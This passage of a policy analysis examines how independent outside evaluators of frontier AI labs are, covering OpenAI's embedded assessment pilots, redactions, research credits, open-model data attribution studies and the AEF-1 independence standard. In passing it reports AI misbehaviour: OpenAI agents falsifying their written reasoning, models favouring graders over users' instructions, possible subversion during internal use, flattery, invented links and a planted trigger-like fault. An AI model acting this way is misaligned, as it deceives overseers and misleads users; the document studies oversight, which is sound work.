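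The regulator would not know whether the model had cheated in 3% of the records or 30%, or whether the tasks resembled anything the model does for customers. The regulator also would not know that OpenAI's staff had apparently been aware of the problem since August. The published report would be consistent with OpenAI calling the fault rare or a critic calling it pervasive.

If Transluce had found the same fault in a released model, readers would be in much the same position, though the Safety and Security Committee would also have the full evidence. If it had found the fault only in an internal model, the public would learn nothing about it.

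Redactions can also make a report look more favourable to OpenAI than the original. Suppose it has five findings that please OpenAI and five that don't. OpenAI has little reason to remove the charts behind the first five and can find a confidential detail in each of the others. Every request might be defensible, yet readers would see the evidence for the praise and have to take the criticism on trust. An assessor could guard against this by publishing the number of redactions that affected favourable and unfavourable findings separately.

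### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

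The complaint about Slack is reasonable, even though full access would be a lot to ask. Colleagues' messages often show that somebody doubted a test before it was called a success in the official document. But the messages also contain private matters and trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could meet much of the need by letting assessors search the channels of the teams they are examining.

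OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Ahmad said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since an assessor can have deep access to a few things without having any access to many others.

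Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the pilot's scope soon after it began. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give Apollo. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement and was not enough to assess Apollo's four claims.

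Apollo had said that the pilot, even on the terms first announced, fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. With the narrower scope, it would fall much further short. One of the claims is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which cannot be verified with access to only part of a training run. Another is that strong tests do not elicit subversion, and verifying this requires running such tests on the models OpenAI actually uses.

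Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may widen the access later. The assessment was planned in two stages, and talks are continuing. If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Apollo should report that it could not assess most of the claims. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can explain such limits publicly, which should help keep readers from mistaking a narrow review for a broad one.

### How Anthropic's arrangement compares

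METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best comparison, because METR has finished it and published its conditions. Anthropic had a redaction right broadly similar to OpenAI's and used it to remove most of the key evidence.

By METR's staffing figures, its work at Anthropic took a little over six person-months. If all six of Apollo's people work full-time at OpenAI for four months, they will put in 24 person-months, nearly four times as much. OpenAI would then be offering more time, though less in some other respects. The extra time will be of limited use if Apollo's team spends it on a small part of one training run.

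Both labs can decide how long outside evaluators stay and what happens afterward. Anthropic's standard bars evaluators from depending financially or operationally on the company they examine, but evaluators who need another invitation for their next project also depend on that company.

### Why an unpaid assessor may still want to please

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Six weeks from early December is mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates the follow-up.

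If OpenAI dislikes the report, Transluce could lose the follow-up assessment, and with it the chance to study models that few outsiders have seen. No fee is at stake, but the follow-up matters more to Transluce's mission than a fee would. Transluce also hopes to build a larger programme of embedded evaluators at AI companies, and other labs will be watching how the first assessment goes. A team in this position might reasonably leave out a minor criticism now to be able to examine something more serious in the spring. This reasoning is attractive because it appeals to the public good, but it will apply again in the spring, when there will be another assessment to protect.

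Chen's response to Apollo shows how pressure on assessors can arise in an ordinary negotiation, without a threat from OpenAI. He expressed disappointment at what he called an "attempt to influence decision making" before the talks had finished. He may only have meant that Meinke had described an unfinished offer unfairly. Still, the other assessors could conclude that public criticism during talks about access is unwelcome.

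Apollo made its complaint in public anyway, while its own access was still under discussion, which is good evidence that assessors who hope for access do not always stay silent. OpenAI has also invited back groups with unflattering findings. Apollo says its earlier joint research with OpenAI showed that the company's models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions. METR had reported that OpenAI's agents falsified some of their written reasoning.

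The assessors have some leverage of their own. Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight because, it says, the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside groups such as Apollo. That argument would look much weaker if Apollo left. OpenAI would also find it hard to replace a well-known critic with a more accommodating group without anyone noticing. But this leverage depends on public attention and may weaken by the third or fourth assessment.

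Transluce and OpenAI could remove much of the pressure by signing the terms of the follow-up before OpenAI sees a draft of the first report. OpenAI could still refuse a third assessment, but a harsh report in January would not put the spring's work at risk. The agreement could also require OpenAI to state a reason, such as a security breach, if it ends the access early, and allow Transluce to publish that reason.

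## Compute credits, lab-released tools and open-weight models

Very few interpretability researchers will ever work inside OpenAI, but far more use something that a lab gives away, such as credits for its models or software for studying them. They usually keep full control of their results. The lab can still influence what they study by choosing which models and methods to make less expensive or easier to use.

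### What the credit programmes offer

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which they can spend over 12 months on any of its publicly available models. Interpretability is among the research areas it wants to support, but the credits are little help with it. They pay for queries through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive an answer but does not show the model's activations.

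OpenAI reviews applications every three months. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers consider whether a proposal fits the programme's research priorities, and anyone who needs more credits has to apply again. A researcher whose first paper embarrassed OpenAI would therefore have to ask OpenAI to support the second. The grants are small enough that a well-funded group could do without them, but OpenAI particularly wants applicants with limited resources, who would miss the credits most.

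OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on the API and gives OpenAI no right to approve or edit a paper, though it asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately. These publication terms are much freer than those for embedded assessors, but OpenAI also has less to protect, since any paying customer could run the same tests.

OpenAI has also invited safety researchers to test models before release, on stricter conditions. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024), which covered o3-mini among other models, let the company withdraw access without notice and read researchers' prompts to enforce the terms. They also forbade any attempt to extract OpenAI's technology. A company has good reason to stop people copying its model, but the clause, read broadly, could also forbid attempts to work out a model's architecture from its word probabilities.

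Anthropic runs a similar programme, which gives free credits for safety and alignment research but no access to unreleased or experimental models. Scientists who use Claude for their own research can get up to $50,000 in credits per project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The August 2026 rules for those science credits let Anthropic choose recipients at its sole discretion, use their names and photographs in advertising, and cancel the programme at any time, but they do not let it approve papers.

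In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 academics through 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). That programme is also mainly for scientists and mathematicians who want to use the models in their work. Neither company's large offer to scientists lets anyone examine the internals of a closed model.

### Free tools and what they make easy

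Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a free set of interpretability tools for every size of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. These tools are more useful to researchers than compute credits. They include sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate part of the model's computation in a form that people can follow more easily. To make the tools, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, which hardly any university group could have afforded to do.

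Anyone can download Google's tools without applying, so Google cannot punish a critic by refusing to renew access. The tools therefore tie researchers to Google less than credits do, but they only work with Gemma 3. A student studying how models represent deception can start on Gemma right away, but may have to train their own autoencoders before studying another model. Many students will sensibly choose Gemma, even if a different model would suit the question better.

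Lab-released tools may also keep a method popular after the lab has lost enthusiasm for it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has "deprioritized" fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders but hopes they will still be useful to others. It also says that ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, will switch its material from the 2024 version of Gemma Scope to the new one. New researchers will therefore practise on Google's models with a kind of tool that Google's own team no longer prioritizes in its research, though the tools may well be good for teaching.

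Anthropic has supported interpretability outside the company through its Fellows programme, which has funded and mentored more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic lists open-source circuit-tracing code among the programme's published work. The code draws a graph of the features that contributed to a model's answer, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, hosts an interactive version. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, and their projects match Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic therefore has some influence over what they study, but other researchers can check the results without access to Claude's internals.

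Prices can push researchers towards a method even if nobody intends it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared three ways of searching a training set for the examples behind a harmful behaviour. Running a probe over the data cost about $30 in rented hardware, a gradient-based method cost $320, and having OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge the examples cost $500 in API fees. The probe was also the most effective, except when the researchers removed only a small number of examples. But a researcher with $1,000 in OpenAI credits could use GPT-5-mini for free and would still have to pay for the hardware to run the probe.

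Most researchers could afford $30 for the probe. On a model a hundred times larger, the probe might cost $3,000 if its cost rose in proportion to model size, while GPT-5-mini would still cost $500 because its only input is the text of the examples. A research group with little money but some OpenAI credits would then have a strong reason to choose GPT-5-mini, which doesn't use the model's internals.

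Free hardware distorts this choice less, because researchers can use it to run any model they can download. At Goodfire's assumed price of $2.50 an hour, $1,000 would pay for 400 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, enough to run the probe 33 times. The benefit shrinks if the donor also picks the model. For example, OpenAI is covering the computing costs of its embedded pilot, but only for work on its own models.

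The evidence that gifts steer interpretability research is indirect. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed the machine learning literature and found that most interpretability research studied models far less capable than the best available, including the best open-weight ones. They named computing requirements and technical complexity as substantial barriers. These barriers evidently affect which models researchers study, so a gift that lowers them probably does too. But the survey did not measure the effect of gifts, and small models would be popular without them. Someone could test the effect by counting the papers that used Gemma 3 before and after its developer released tools for it in December 2025, and comparing the change with that for a similar model whose developer released none.

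### Tracing behaviour to training data in open models

Researchers can study open models without asking a lab for anything. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but not its full training data. The research institute Ai2 publishes the weights of its Olmo models along with their training data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluation tools, so researchers can investigate how a model came to behave as it does as well as what it is doing now.

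Goodfire used this openness to study a fault in OLMo 2 7B. Near the end of the model's training, Ai2 had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers to a prompt was labelled as better. Before this stage, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but afterwards it often complied. It still refused when the researchers removed the word limit, so the formatting instruction seemed to weaken its response to the harm.

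To find the cause, the researchers took harmful prompts that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. They ran both replies through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the differences in its activations to get a direction that represented the change in behaviour. They then calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. In the top five pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

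Such a match could be a coincidence, so the researchers retrained the model on edited data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Twenty other AI models had written the training answers, and removing the contributions of the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. The retraining results are good evidence that the data caused the behaviour, and the researchers could obtain them only because Ai2 had published both the data and the checkpoint from just before DPO.

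Goodfire then tried to predict such faults before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find which concepts distinguished preferred from rejected answers in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. In their main experiments, they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the model's features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%.

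The trained model had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a fault too odd for anyone to have written a test for it. It also flattered people who asked nonsensical physics questions and gave invented links when asked about sensitive topics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* acknowledges that the company could only partly correct the flattery and the invented links.

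As a check, the researchers planted a fault by adding goblins to some training answers. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and Goodfire reports that its method found the cause and removed the effect. This resembles the secret test that Duflo and colleagues mention, except that Goodfire knew what it was looking for. The test would be more convincing if an outsider chose the fault.

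Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the methods into Silico, its paid product. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports contrary evidence from experiments on Olmo 3 7B. Many broad behaviours reappeared even when the researchers trained the model on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. They suspect that training shifts the model into acting like an assistant, and that these behaviours come with the shift rather than from a few bad examples. Refusal was the main exception. The researchers used a small sample of data from an earlier training stage, so their result doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's. But Goodfire's clearest success was with refusals, which may be the easiest case.

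A rival can check Goodfire's result by downloading the same checkpoint, removing the same pairs and seeing whether the harmful behaviour falls by 63%, much as the colleges in Gujarat re-sampled the chimneys. Because anyone can repeat this test, readers don't have to decide how far to trust Goodfire, and Anthropic's shares in the company matter very little to the result.

Goodfire did not need Ai2's permission to look for faults either. Ai2 has since publicised the work, although it exposed problems in Ai2's data. The work also benefits Ai2 by showing what researchers can do with a fully open model.

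### Publicly funded access to large models

Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running a large one is expensive. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models for researchers. The U.S. National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to set it up, and a supercomputer centre at the University of Illinois provides the computing capacity, according to NDIF.

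A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with NNsight, a free software library. The code might run the model on a question, save the activations at layer 40, and run it again with some of them changed. NDIF runs this code on a model already loaded on its machines and sends back only the results the researcher asked for. Many people can share the same copy of the model, so nobody has to pay for a cluster of chips to study it.

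Researchers who use NDIF don't need the labs' credit programmes, but they still depend on the labs' decisions about what to release. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. If companies stopped publishing the weights of large models, NDIF would be left with ageing ones. NDIF also depends on government grants from the NSF, which can end too, but the NSF has no model of its own to protect from criticism.

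NNsight could also be useful for closed models. NDIF describes it as a way to probe a large model without taking custody of its weights, so a lab that agreed to use it could offer auditors the kind of interface that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

### What an auditor can establish with each kind of access

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need information about a model as well as access to it, and that the two should increase together. They suggest black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with detailed information suits a model that is far more capable than its predecessor, or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. The table compares these levels with the two kinds of open model.

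| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries to a closed model | That the model did something harmful in a test | Whether it has faults the tests missed, and what causes those they found |
| Grey-box access to a closed model | How likely rare answers are, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | Most of what happens inside the model |
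| White-box access to a closed model | Whether the internals show signs of something the outputs hide | How training produced it, unless the lab shares its records |
| White-box access plus training data and checkpoints | Which parts of training probably caused a behaviour | Whether the lab's records are complete |
| An open-weight model | The same as white-box access, in a form others can repeat | How training produced it, and anything about closed models |
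| A fully open model | Which training examples caused a behaviour, with retraining as a test | Anything about closed models |

An auditor can prove the most about the models in the last two rows, but the public mostly wants to know about the others. Suppose a lab claims that its new closed model does not deceive users. A team could show that a probe catches nearly every planted lie in Olmo, publish all its data and have three other groups confirm the result. The lab's claim would still be as uncertain as before, because nobody would have examined the lab's model.

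The team could not assume that its probe would work on the closed model either. Two studies of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular quirk or fault, give reason for doubt. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that what interpretability tools detect in these models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined 19 such models with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate layers into words, and found that the training recipe was the main factor in how much the lens revealed. Labs keep their recipes secret, so an outsider cannot tell in advance whether a tool that worked on Olmo will miss the same fault in Claude.

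Work on open models is still useful to an auditor of closed ones. It can show which tools are worth using in an audit and how often they raise false alarms. It can also help regulators ask better questions. After Goodfire's study of OLMo 2, a regulator could ask a lab whether it had searched its own preference data for answers that comply with harmful requests, and what happened when it removed them. The lab could decline to answer, but it would have a harder time claiming that no method for checking exists.

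Governments could also require labs to open their models to inspection. In March 2026 the European Commission drafted rules for its own evaluations of general-purpose models. The rules would give the Commission access to the models' weights and to everything else the developer's employees can access, and would let it make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

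Uuk objected, however, that the draft's independence criteria for outside experts focus on formal contracts and omit research funding and computing access. An expert whose laboratory relied on a large free allocation of computing from one developer might therefore count as independent. He wants evaluators to have no current ties of this kind to any developer of general-purpose models. That rule is reasonable for an allocation a laboratory could not replace, but disclosure would be enough for $1,000 in credits.

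## Independence standards for AI evaluators and their critics

AI evaluators have written their own definition of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum's September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter than AEF-1 about ownership and business ties. Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in his first essay, then reviewed AEF-1 in a second essay in December and found gaps in most of its conflict-of-interest rules.

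### What AEF-1 forbids and what it lets evaluators disclose

The clearest ban in AEF-1 is in Section 2.2, which Bak-Coleman quotes. It requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Control is a high threshold, since a lab that owned most of an evaluator would plainly meet it, but a lab that provided 40% of the evaluator's income might have considerable influence without giving it any orders.

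AEF-1 treats several other ties as matters for disclosure. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The items in that section include equity stakes, such as a stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator, and evaluation staff who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor. On this wording, an evaluator with a staff member who also works for a lab could meet the disclosure requirement by answering yes and explaining the arrangement.

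Under Requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, which can be stricter than the checklist. Transluce wrote its policy to fit this requirement. The policy requires people with a significant financial interest in a lab to recuse themselves, while the checklist would only require them to disclose the interest.

SecureBio, a group that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped develop AEF-1 and has explained how it complies. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment but never accepts funding that depends on its results. Its public reports state whether it received any money. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it makes them look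 bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

The table compares these rules with those in the open letter.

| Tie to a lab | AEF-1 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| The tested lab controls the evaluator | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A competing lab controls the evaluator | Not forbidden by section 2.2; any equity stake must be disclosed | Forbidden |
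| A lab owns a small stake in the evaluator | Must be disclosed | Unclear, because "owned" could mean partly or mostly owned |
| Pay depends on the findings | SecureBio refuses it as part of meeting the standard | Forbidden |
| The evaluator does other business with a lab | Must be disclosed if it is a relevant conflict | Forbidden if significant |
| An evaluator also works for the lab | Must be disclosed | Must be disclosed and mitigated |
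| An evaluator is discussing a job with the lab | Must be disclosed if it is a relevant conflict, but has no checklist question | Must be disclosed and mitigated |

AEF-1 works best when an evaluator publishes enough for readers to check its answers. In August 2026 Transluce released a study of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of various models. Along with its AEF-1 disclosure, Transluce published the transcripts and a template of the legal agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A reader who distrusts Transluce's donors can read the terms and rescore the conversations. METR also filled in the AEF-1 checklist for its assessment of Anthropic, but readers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic removed.

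### The open letter's stricter conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, six days after Sam Altman's pledge on access. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want every frontier lab to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let those organisations say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.

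The letter bars frontier AI companies from owning or governing an embedded evaluator. The evaluator also may not have "other significant commercial business" with them or accept any reward that depends on its findings. These bans cover frontier companies in general, including competitors of the tested lab.

The ban on other business could be expensive for some signatories. Jacob Steinhardt runs Transluce, which hopes to earn more from products such as Docent. If Anthropic became a large paying customer for Docent, Transluce would no longer meet the letter's conditions for an embedded evaluator. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which caps its income from AI developers at 10% of revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo sits on the board of Apollo Research, which wants to sell its monitoring software to the most advanced AI companies. All three signed in a personal capacity. They may be willing to give up this income,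 or may think it would not count as "significant", which the letter does not define.

A threshold would settle most such cases. For example, the Forum could count business with frontier labs as significant once it provided more than 5% of an evaluator's income. An evaluator with an income of $10 million a year could then earn up to $500,000 selling software to labs and still examine them. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as the accountants' 15% is, but an outsider could check whether an evaluator had exceeded it.

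Judged by the letter's other conditions, the pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic are far from what the signatories wanted. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a lab's "highly privileged employees", including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. That is hard to reconcile with Apollo having to inform OpenAI before it discusses anything substantive with an employee who is not on the approved list. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models also breaks the letter's publication condition, which allows only redactions that protect specific interests, such as intellectual property and public safety. OpenAI does meet one condition, because Transluce can take its findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

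The letter allows redactions only for "critical" interests. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment might qualify, because a lab could fairly describe information that would help its rivals as intellectual property. If the lab decides which interests are critical, it could remove most of the evidence, as Anthropic did, and still claim to have followed the letter.

### Goodfire under both texts

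AEF-1 would allow Goodfire to examine OpenAI while Anthropic is a Goodfire shareholder. The ban on control does not apply because OpenAI, the company being examined, does not own or run Goodfire. Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. The takeover talks with OpenAI would surely count as a potential conflict too, so Goodfire would have to disclose them under the general duty, though one paragraph could cover both disclosures.

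AEF-1 might let Goodfire evaluate an Anthropic model if it disclosed Anthropic's stake, because the stake is probably too small to give Anthropic control. The SEC's Rule 2-01 would not let an accounting firm audit a client that owned a stake in it, even if the firm disclosed the stake.

Whether the letter would disqualify Goodfire depends on what "owned" means. If it means mostly owned, Goodfire qualifies, and Anthropic could buy 10% of every evaluator without breaking the condition. If it includes a small shareholding, Goodfire is disqualified from evaluating OpenAI as well as Anthropic, because its shareholder is a frontier company. The signatories probably meant an evaluator run by a lab, since they wrote "owned or governed". It would be clearer, and would fit the risks better, to ban any direct stake in the tested company and require disclosure of stakes that its competitors hold.

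The ban on other commercial business is likely to matter more for Goodfire. If OpenAI bought a large licence for Silico and also wanted Goodfire as an independent evaluator, the two companies would have to choose between the sale and the evaluation under the letter's terms. The ban would also keep Goodfire's current assignment, which looks like contract work, separate from any later audit of the models it helped to debug.

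### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman begins his second essay with an invented case in which the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy found an AI company. Andy gives his shares to his sister Ann, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. The father has also invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating it, Ann offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman points out that none of the specific questions on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

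He is right about the checklist, but Andy would still have broken the standard if he kept quiet, because anyone would consider the job offer a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. The general duty to disclose depends on an honest evaluator noticing and admitting the conflict. A specific question makes the conflict harder to forget, and an evaluator who wants to hide it has to lie instead of staying silent.

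#### Recent jobs and job offers

The employment question in the AEF-1 checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR's checklist for that report did not mention his earlier job.

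Medical and scientific journals have long handled past ties by asking about interests held within a set period. *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Under the same rule, an evaluator who left OpenAI in September 2025 would have to disclose the job until September 2029. This would do the field almost no harm, since the evaluator could still do the work. A ban of the same length would be a mistake while so few people can evaluate frontier models.

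METR publicly disclosed the job talks during its assessment of Anthropic, but a regulator who looked only at the answer about simultaneous work would have missed them. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about jobs in the past four years and any current job talks.

A past tie also does not prove that a report is biased. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI before co-writing Transluce's mental health study, which still included an unfavorable result for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study found that GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced users' delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models.

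#### Ownership by a competitor

Section 2.2 covers only the company under test, so Anthropic could control an evaluator that examines OpenAI, or the reverse. The open letter closes this gap for embedded evaluators, but AEF-1 also applies to other evaluations.

Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as his example, although he acknowledges that the announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over it. A small stake calls for a milder remedy than a ban. He cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that those ties affect. A similar rule for AI could let Goodfire's researchers analyse an OpenAI model while another group decided what the analysis showed about OpenAI's claims.

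#### Relatives and colleagues

The third objection is that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Even Transluce's recusal rule extends only to spouses, partners and dependants, so Andy could give his shares to his sister and have no interest left to report under it.

Independence standards could easily be extended to siblings and parents with large holdings, but friendships would be harder to cover. METR voluntarily disclosed its staff's social ties to lab employees, and Gyges then used the disclosure against it. Evaluators would be more willing to make such disclosures if everyone had to. To protect privacy, staff could report close relationships to their own organisation, which would publish only how many people on the team had one and whether it had moved anyone off the work.

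#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on current evaluations. Andy worries that he will not be invited back if his report is critical. AEF-1's wording supports this objection, because section 2.2 concerns control that a company exercised, and a lab does not need to exercise any if the evaluator already fears losing access.

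The letter comes closer, because its signatories want labs not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. They also mention protection from lawsuits and secure funding. Refusing to renew access could be retaliation too, but a lab can always give another reason, such as a busy release schedule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous assessments on terms that both sides agree in advance, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator would have fewer renewals to worry about, and a lab that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a reason.

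They compare embedded assessment with inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. Bak-Coleman likewise notes that the Forum's model is based on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors, like bank supervisors, work for a public regulator. A voluntary standard cannot give AI evaluators the security that comes with that arrangement, but AEF-1 could at least require them to disclose when they are negotiating further access while writing a report.

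#### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Andy's father has invested in the company that his son's organisation evaluates, and the checklist has no question about such investments. The ban on financial control doesn't cover the father, because he is not the company being evaluated.

The letter is no stronger on this point, because its bans cover what frontier companies own, govern or buy, and a foundation that holds Anthropic shares is not a frontier company. Transluce's yearly figure for gifts from lab employees already goes beyond what either text expressly requires. The Forum could ask every evaluator for a similar figure covering all donors with large AI holdings. Some evaluators would have to answer that they don't know, which would itself be useful information.

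### Evaluators who write their own rules

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in AEF-1 sent him the standard, which led him to write the second. The Forum's own documents offer the best answer to his criticisms. AEF-1's full title describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, and the letter's signatories concede that their list "is not comprehensive" and that much more work is needed. SecureBio, for instance, adds its own practices of keeping a set of test questions private, withholding solutions from the companies, and publishing its own report alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate.

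This is a fair defence of a first version, but it is weaker if people treat compliance with AEF-1 as proof of independence. A lab could announce that an evaluator had met the field's standard, and few readers would know that the evaluator might have met it by disclosing a serious conflict of interest.

The evaluators also have an interest in where the minimum is set. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, SecureBio helped to develop the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR's staff contributed to it. These groups now publish evaluations under rules they helped to write, and fill in the checklist themselves. People who draft a rule tend to think their own arrangements are reasonable. The questions Bak-Coleman finds missing, about recent jobs at labs, donors' shares and friendships, would have been awkward for several groups in the field.

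Few other people knew enough to write the first version, and the evaluators did accept rules that expose them to criticism. But Bak-Coleman's complaint that about a third of the standard's 39 references are to the drafters' own work is more damaging than it sounds, because medical journals already had questions about past jobs and competitors' products that the drafters could have used. A reviewer from medicine or accounting would probably have caught most of these gaps quickly.

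The Forum could invite such a reviewer to help revise the standard and check a sample of completed checklists. The SEC does not audit companies itself, so it can tighten Rule 2-01 without losing clients. No equivalent body can order AI evaluators to correct a misleading disclosure.

### What auditing experts, labs and regulators want

The auditing framework that Miles Brundage and his colleagues published in January 2026 covers both the quality of an audit and the auditor's ties. Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams and now runs AVERI, an institute that studies AI verification. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework has 47 co-authors. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the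 auditor.

The framework's ban on direct stakes for lead auditors matters more at the higher levels, because the auditor sees more that readers cannot check. A higher level does not mean that the auditor is more independent. Goodfire may get close to continuous access to an OpenAI training run, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI. An independent team that could only query the finished model would be freer to publish but would learn much less.

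The labs ask for less than the signatories of the evaluators' letter, who want every frontier company to host assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, issued a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. The report recommends them "where appropriate", and developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

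The industry report also uses "independence" in a narrower sense, to describe methods that differ from the developer's. It gives outside assessments three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, testing a model with independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Frontier Model Forum explains that in a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether its conclusions are well supported. Apollo's task of checking OpenAI's claims is mostly confirmatory. Methodological independence is valuable because a second method can reveal an error that the first one missed. But a lab could get it from a wholly owned subsidiary that used different tests, so it does not establish who can be trusted to report the result.

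Regulators will have to decide that question because their rules now depend on it. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. The audit covers requirements such as publishing the company's approach to catastrophic risks, and need not involve looking inside a model. Even so, a lab that must hire an auditor will want to know which firms qualify.

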